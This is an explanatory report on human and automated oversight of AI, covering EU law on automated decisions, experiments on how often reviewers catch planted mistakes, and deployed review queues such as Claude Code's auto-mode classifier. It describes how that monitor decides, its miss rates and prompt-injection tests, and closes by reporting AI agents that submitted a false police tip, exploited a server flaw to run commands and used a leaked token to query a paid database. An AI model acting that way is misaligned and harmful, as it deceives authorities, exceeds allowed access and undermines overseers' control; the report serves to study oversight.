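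An organization may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the organization must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such a decision must contain suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" could have made the rule easy to escape, since a company could add an employee who approves everything. Courts have partly closed this gap. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in some decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, so it treated those decisions as automated. Later that year, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender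 relies heavily on it to decide whether to grant a loan. Adding a bank clerk at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the rule.

Both rulings concern what the person contributed. A reviewer with a minute and a half per case may meet the standard for simple cases, but a reviewer who has accepted every one of several thousand recommendations would be hard to defend. Neither ruling sets a minimum time or catch rate, so companies still have to guess what meets the standard.

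In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. Its draft would replace the general ban on automated decisions with a list of situations in which they are allowed. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa objected that this would make automated decisions easier. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change.

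The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before talks between the institutions could begin. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force.

### Green's objection to oversight mandates

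Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

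Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to judge an algorithm's recommendations, which they do badly. Officials often defer to a poor recommendation or override a good one, and explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help. The policy makes matters worse by reassuring the public. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official may take the blame for a system they didn't choose and couldn't properly assess.

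Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. EASA applied a similar burden of proof to flying with one pilot, but Green would apply it to the human check as well as the machine.

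Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) extend his concern to newer AI in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They warn that an organization can keep human oversight in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to question the system. They offer this as a framework and don't estimate how common the problem is.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, contrast older police software with general-purpose models. The older software produced a limited output, such as the probability that two faces matched. Developers could measure its error rate, and it was clear where the officer's judgement began. A general-purpose model may instead summarise a witness statement or write an analysis. Its text can leave out an important fact even if every sentence is true, and the model has done much of the work of interpreting the evidence that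 the officer was supposed to do. Relins and Birks recommend that police pause operational use of these models until better evidence exists.

Defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors isn't its only purpose. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others in "Humans in the Loop" (2023). A person can be accountable for a decision, give reasons for it, treat the people affected with dignity or slow down a process that would otherwise move too fast. The three scholars also criticise lawmakers for adding a human without deciding which of these jobs that person should do.

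A right of appeal is the best part of this reply. Someone who contests a decision often brings facts the system never had, such as proof that a debt was paid. An official who hears appeals sees fewer cases than a reviewer who must approve every decision, and starts each one with a reason to suspect a mistake. Green's evidence that people supervise a stream of algorithmic advice poorly is less damaging to this kind of review.

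Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a right to appeal can leave many wrong decisions uncorrected. From 2015, the government used averaged tax data to calculate whether welfare recipients had been overpaid, with far less human checking than before. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Some of them appealed, and in 2017 a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that the method had no legal basis. The government didn't challenge those rulings, which applied only to the individual cases, and kept using the method until late 2019. Many other people paid without appealing because they didn't know the calculation was wrong or couldn't face a dispute.

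Green is therefore right that a human check on individual decisions can't make up for a bad system, and the same is true of appeals. But removing human review wouldn't have helped the Australians who won their cases. A law can keep the right to appeal and still require evidence that the system and its routine checks work.

### Function and form in the rules

The table separates the aim of each rule from the arrangement it requires.

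| Rule | Function | Required form |
|---|---|---|
| US meat law | Keep unfit meat off the market | A government inspector examines every carcass |
| European crew rule | Keep flights safe | Two pilots on jet airliners |
| US audit law | Make company accounts reliable | An independent auditor, with methods set by professional standards |
| Article 14, general rule | Prevent or reduce harm from high-risk AI | People able to understand, override and stop the system |
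| Article 14, biometric rule | Prevent action on false matches | Two people verify each match |
| Article 22 | Protect people from unfair automated decisions | Real human involvement, or an exception with safeguards |

Audit law has adapted best. It required auditors to be independent, which was the part least likely to go out of date, and let the profession replace vouching with sampling and tests of controls. Because meat law required the inspection of each carcass, the department had to keep a method that couldn't detect bacteria and add other defences against them.

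Article 14's general rule is closer to audit law. It would allow a company to replace a review queue with automated checks and exception handling, as long as people could still intervene. It does require people to oversee the system, so software alone can't satisfy it. Its weakness is that it sets no catch rate, so a provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without showing that anyone would press the button in time.

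Article 22 is somewhat more specific about the form of oversight, because an organization that can't use an exception must involve a person in each significant decision. The courts have interpreted this to mean that the person must have real influence, which makes a token review harder to defend. But a person with real influence can still have poor judgement, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure the results.

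The biometric rule is the most rigid part of Article 14, and its value depends on how independently the two people work. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in a hundred. But both may be looking at the same blurred photograph beside a face that the software chose for its similarity. If that leads them to make the same mistakes, they will still confirm one false match in ten, as one person would alone.

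## Experiments on human and automated checkers

Article 14 and similar rules rely on people to notice an AI system's mistakes. Researchers can measure how often people do this by planting mistakes and recording who catches them.

### One dangerous command per session

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared this automated check with people approving each action. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

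Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode alone blocked 800 commands and the tester alone blocked 6. The remaining figures in this table follow from the totals.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The testers' drop looks like approval fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of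 dangerous commands even early in a session.

The setting may have made the testers careless, since they weren't working on their own code and may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. But people often take more care when they know they're being evaluated, so developers at work could do better or worse than 13.6%.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Its article gives no count of the harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. As the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Even so, these weaknesses don't easily explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, so asking the developer is a poor check on obviously dangerous commands.

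### When players expect an attack

People did much better in a browser game in which they approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, based on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The game warned players what to look for, though, and about a third of the commands were threats.

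The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands, including a routine one to clear old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one safe command in five. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a developer who blocked a fifth of the safe ones would interrupt the agent about 200 times for each real threat, and few people would keep that up for long.

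The command that players missed most often, "npm run analyze", looks harmless because it only names a script. The agent's history log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server, yet players approved the command 65% of the time. The game's creator says it isn't an academic study, and its players were self-selected. But this example suggests that a prompt can fail even when the person is alert, because the question in it is about the wrong thing.

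### Checking the work and still missing the mistake

Reviewers who take the job seriously can also fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect but passed the automatic tests. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

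In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of 71 attempts, but fixed the defect in only 28. In many cases they ran generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five cases they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

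Time and skill mattered more. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They got better at choosing what to check, without checking more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The result is still encouraging for companies that want to keep human reviewers, since they could plant known mistakes and tell each reviewer which ones they had missed.

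A single visible failure may have less effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had plainly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is suggestive at best, but it is worrying for review queues, where a reviewer may see hundreds of good outputs between bad ones.

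### Following the AI's advice

Automation bias is harder to avoid when a reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming their own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

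The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations that half the doctors received. These doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who received the original advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Training and the freedom to ignore the advice weren't enough to protect these doctors from the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

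A European Commission experiment found the same weakness in work that Article 14 will cover. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions using an AI system's recommendations (EU Policy Lab, 2025). They were as likely to follow a system that hadn't been designed to be fair as one that had. The fairer system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. Making the AI fairer, a form of checking at the source, helped applicants more than relying on an overseer to correct it.

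### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

Breast cancer screening is a stronger test of replacing human checks, because later diagnoses reveal much of what the radiologists missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

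Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, report that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the standard group (61,248 against 109,692), or about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07. Yet radiologists found more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262, or 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. The rate of false alarms was almost the same.

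The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Sensitivity, the medical term for the catch rate, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

AI-supported reading: 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%

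Standard double reading: 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and the researchers had set the limit at 20% more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, estimate that the AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, since the upper end of the interval was just below the limit, but the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance.

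Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional tumours would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a tumour early can save a life, but every detection raises the sensitivity figure, whether or not it helps the patient. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that researchers still need to study later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness.

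MASAI shows that the rarity of a problem doesn't by itself make people poor at catching it. In the standard group, fewer than 7 women in 1,000 had a cancer that either the radiologists found or doctors diagnosed before the next screening. Pairs of radiologists caught nearly three-quarters of these cancers, a far better rate than Anthropic's testers achieved with one dangerous command per session. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but radiologists train for years and reading scans is their job, while a developer answering permission prompts is trying to finish other work.

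At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, but the software removed most of the second readings. Because the software both sorted and marked the scans, the trial can't show how much each function contributed.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, went further by estimating how AI would do alone. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. The remaining radiologist seems to add something, but considerably less than a second reader would once have added.

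### What planted mistakes leave out

Experimenters can only plant mistakes that someone has already thought of, and their choice strongly affects the results. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so a different set of tasks could have made the same people look like good or poor reviewers. Similarly, auto mode's 89% is a catch rate for the kinds of danger that Anthropic's staff could recognise and write down. None of these experiments can show whether a person would notice a new kind of failure that no classifier has learned to look for.

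MASAI avoids part of this problem because nobody planted the cancers. But radiologists know what disease they are looking for, and tumours don't change their appearance to get past the software.

Experiments on catch rates also provide little evidence about accountability. Anthropic's testers had no obligations to a customer and would never have had to explain why they approved something.

Changes in skill are the hardest thing to test, because they happen over years and most of these studies lasted minutes or hours. Mitchell and colleagues expect automation to erode expertise, so they recommend rotating overseers and deliberately preserving their skills. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so they had learned to read mammograms before this software began sorting the scans. The trial can't show how well a radiologist who trains with the software from the start will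 read the difficult cases in twenty years.

### When two checkers beat one

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were most likely to succeed when people outperformed the AI on their own, or when the task was to create content.

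Those experiments predate today's AI agents, but newer ones show much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates the earlier work automatically as studies appear, covers 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. A company that only compares its reviewers with and without AI would miss this shortfall.

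The number of commands stopped depends heavily on whether one objection is enough. In Anthropic's study, letting either the tester or auto mode stop a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, six more than auto mode alone. Requiring both to object would have stopped 137, or 13%. A company that lets developers overrule the software could lose most of its protection, though a warning from the software might make developers look harder than these testers did.

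Adding a person gained so little partly because testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it allowed. A human check might still be worth paying for when mistakes are very expensive. In the earlier example with $10,000 mistakes, it had to catch one in forty of the software's misses to pay for itself, and these testers caught about one in nineteen. But six commands are too few to be sure of that rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

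Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure can work better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared how well an AI system and paid online raters checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

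That gain amounts to about 30 sentences. The 280 sentences received an average of 5.5 human ratings each, or about 1,500 in total, which is about 50 ratings for every extra correct verdict. That many ratings could be worthwhile for a safety test but not for routine work.

Dividing questions between people and an AI by the AI's confidence fails if the AI is just as confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on a wider range of questions, found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A perfect division could therefore have raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. Dividing the questions by confidence raised it from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The study used a small model, GPT-5-mini, and raters without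 special expertise, so better models or expert reviewers might produce a different result.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many reviewers a company needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 750 audits of patient records and calculated how much human review each agent would need to reach 76% reliability. Two agents had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but the first needed review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. A company choosing between them by accuracy would probably pick the first, which needs more review.

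People and AI can also work separately before someone combines their answers, which prevents either from influencing the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulations with more than 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. The advantage was greatest for complex, open-ended questions. Few review queues work this way, since a reviewer usually starts with the AI's proposal.

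When reviewers see an AI's output, its evidence can be more useful than its judgment. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance on sentences where their AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong. When raters saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. Using these raters for the low-confidence sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

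In a later round, the average accuracy of raters from the same pool working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A company that tests a review screen on new staff would have to test it again once those staff are experienced.

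## Human review queues in deployed AI systems

Records from deployed systems cover months of ordinary work with real consequences, while experiments cover only an hour or two of people checking AI. However, the companies running these systems choose which figures to publish. Three queues have changed quickly enough to compare: developers approving a coding agent's actions, moderators reviewing posts on Facebook and Instagram, and programmers reviewing AI-written code.

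### Developers approving an agent's actions

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so even careful reviewers would have a high approval rate. But testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved most of the dangerous commands planted in it, which suggests that many approvals are reflexive.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan arrives once per task and describes the work in terms the user understands, while permission prompts can arrive hundreds of times a day, each about a single command. The rejections show that people will push back when they get a question they can answer. The 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

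Many users had already turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts off. An automated check would add review to those sessions, where no person was approving anything.

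Anthropic published a study in February 2026 on how users' habits change with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners.

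Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions users stop. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have prevented damage.

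The comparison also has a simpler explanation. Anthropic noted in the study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been adjusting the product to suit themselves. People who disliked working this way may also have stopped using the product long before their 750th session.

Claude's longest turns also became harder to monitor as they grew longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Human oversight was also less common in complex tasks, where mistakes were harder to foresee. On Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build their own agents, 87% of actions in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks such as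 searching for unknown security flaws.

Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That resembles Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, in which producers pass on the problems they can't solve. But only 11% of these pauses were requests for approval before acting. Most were about choosing an approach, gathering test results or clarifying the request, so they can't replace a check on actions that Claude wrongly believes are safe.

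### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software decides which actions to let through:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can inspect them later using version control, which keeps a record of every change.
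3. A classifier examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It starts with a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier looks at the action again and reasons about it before deciding.

Auto mode disables the broad rules that many users had written, because a rule allowing any Python program would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

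The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions, and uses a separate probe to look for such attacks. But if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier lacks the information to determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

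Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the check:

| Test | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. An agent that stopped for 8.5% of harmless actions would bring back the interruptions that led users to turn off the prompts.

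The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and Claude might overwrite the change's history. The classifier has to guess whether the user meant that, which the user already knows. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually reads every prompt carefully.

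When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The fallback to manual approval after repeated blocks should rarely interrupt ordinary work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would take 5,000 actions on average to reach the limit of twenty blocks. In automated runs, nobody is there to answer a prompt, so Claude Code stops the process instead.

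Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. To test the check against prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 hidden attacks ten times each on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the check, fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against the latest Claude models, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance.

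The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex show more clearly how much an automated reviewer can help. 19% of attacks succeeded without the reviewer, and about 6% succeeded with it. The comparison between the two companies' products is weaker evidence because Anthropic paid for it, it used Trajectory Labs' browser connection instead of either company's own, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

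### Flagged sessions with and without the check

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live business database. Harmful actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

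Users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one, so those who chose auto mode may have worked on safer projects or written clearer instructions. A model also did the grading, and it may have misjudged what a user had asked for.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes appear to differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, and that 63 in each mode involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. A blocked command might make a session more likely to be flagged, which would produce this kind of gap. Anthropic gives the percentages but not the number of sessions behind them.

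The result still agrees with the experiment on planted commands, which has different weaknesses. Together they make it likely that auto mode is safer than the way most people had been using the prompts, but they don't show that it is safer than careful review.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that from the following week auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published safety data on auto mode cover only Claude Code. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but someone using an agent for office work can't take back an email that a customer has already read. The same miss rate could therefore cause more lasting harm outside programming.

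### Meta's content moderators

Meta had used AI for years to find spam and abusive posts, while paying people at outside firms such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on these firms as it introduced more advanced systems over the next few years.

RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* reports that Meta considered some work better suited to AI, including repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. Meta said in its announcement that people would still review some content and would keep a key role in some decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

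Human review usually takes only the reviewer's time, but reviewing graphic content could also harm the reviewer, which is a humane argument for automating it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

The case for having AI review scams is less clear. Meta can update a model everywhere at once, which is faster than retraining thousands of moderators. But scammers can try variations of a post until one gets past the model, then use that version widely. Human moderators' decisions are harder to predict because moderators disagree with one another.

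By June, Meta had replaced about half of its human moderation on Facebook and Instagram and was aiming for more than 90% automation by late 2026, according to OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns*. That page is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so its figures may be wrong. If they are right, the change is happening much faster than "over the next few years" suggested.

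Half of human reviews is less than half of all moderation, since software already handled many posts without a person. It also may not be half of the reviewers' work. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 posts a day, of which 500 take half a minute each and 500 take two minutes each. If AI takes over the quick ones, it replaces half of the reviews but only a fifth of the work.

There is little public evidence about errors. Meta said in its announcement that, in early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Meta reported this result itself, and only for one kind of content. It may not hold for posts whose meaning depends on irony or local politics.

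The OECD page also mentions a concern raised by the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, that systematic errors could affect millions of decisions. When one moderator misunderstands a slang word, colleagues may still judge it correctly, but a model may make the same mistake about every post that contains it. For example, human moderators might wrongly judge 5% of a million posts, with their errors spread evenly, while an AI system wrongly judges only 2%. If all 20,000 of the AI's errors fell among the 40,000 posts written in one dialect, half of the posts in that dialect would be judged wrongly, even though the overall error rate had fallen.

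Keeping people to review appeals would uncover some of these mistakes, but only where Meta had removed something and the user objected. Nobody appeals when the software classifies a scam as harmless and leaves it up. To measure both kinds of error, Meta would need people to review a random sample of all the AI's decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

### Programmers reviewing AI-written code

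At most software companies, a programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code. Claude Code's automated check lets the agent edit project files freely because a person can review the edits later, and its default rules stop the agent from bypassing that review by sending changes straight to the main version. Some human checking has therefore moved from individual actions to finished work.

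According to Anthropic, companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests per user, which leaves reviewers more to do. If reviewers were already busy 80% of the time, a 25% increase would use up all their spare capacity, and any further growth would create a backlog that never cleared. Reviewers who had been busy 70% of the time would now be busy 87.5%. In the simplest textbook queue, waiting and review together would then take, on average, eight times as long as the review alone, up from about three times.

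Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, examined records from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer. The average pull request was 154% larger, and there were 9% more bugs per developer. Some of the extra review time was probably spent waiting, and teams that adopted AI heavily may have differed in other ways. The figures also predate most of the growth in coding agents, so they are better evidence that reviewing became a bottleneck than of how serious the bottleneck is now.

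Reviewers of other AI-generated work have similar complaints. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* draws on an industry panel they held at a New Zealand university. By their account, writing a document used to be about 80% of the work and reviewing it 20%, and AI has reversed those shares. These figures are impressions, not measurements, but such a shift can save a company time and still overload its experts. Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If it now takes one hour to generate and four to review, the total time has halved but the review time has doubled.

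Some reviewers told Tate and Yang that they had to "let it go" when they couldn't keep up. If overworked experts resign, the company may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more and approve its work faster. The queue would then appear to recover while reviewers caught a smaller share of the problems.

Some companies no longer have people approve each action an AI agent takes, but still have them review the finished work. At Adobe, a team that maintains prices and promotions for more than 90 countries has agents build and verify web pages, and engineers review the finished pull requests. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, has agents work overnight and leave pull requests for people to review in the morning.

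The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of AI's role in the outages. Such a rule gives more work to the people who already have the least time, so it will help only if the company also gives them time to read the changes.

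Besides reading more code, a company can have agents make smaller changes, which are easier to understand, or require tests for the mistakes that would do the most damage. It could also follow Deming's rule and keep senior review for code that handles payments or customer data, while changes to an internal tool need only pass automated tests.

### Actions that nobody noticed

When nobody approves an agent's actions, someone still has to find out what it did. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken actions it should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

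In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not submitting forms.

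Claude sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they hadn't known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter kept a false lead away from investigators, but it also meant that nobody at the department saw a reason to complain.

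Other cases involved more skill. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company considers their real-world impact minimal and says that, to its knowledge, none involved customer data.

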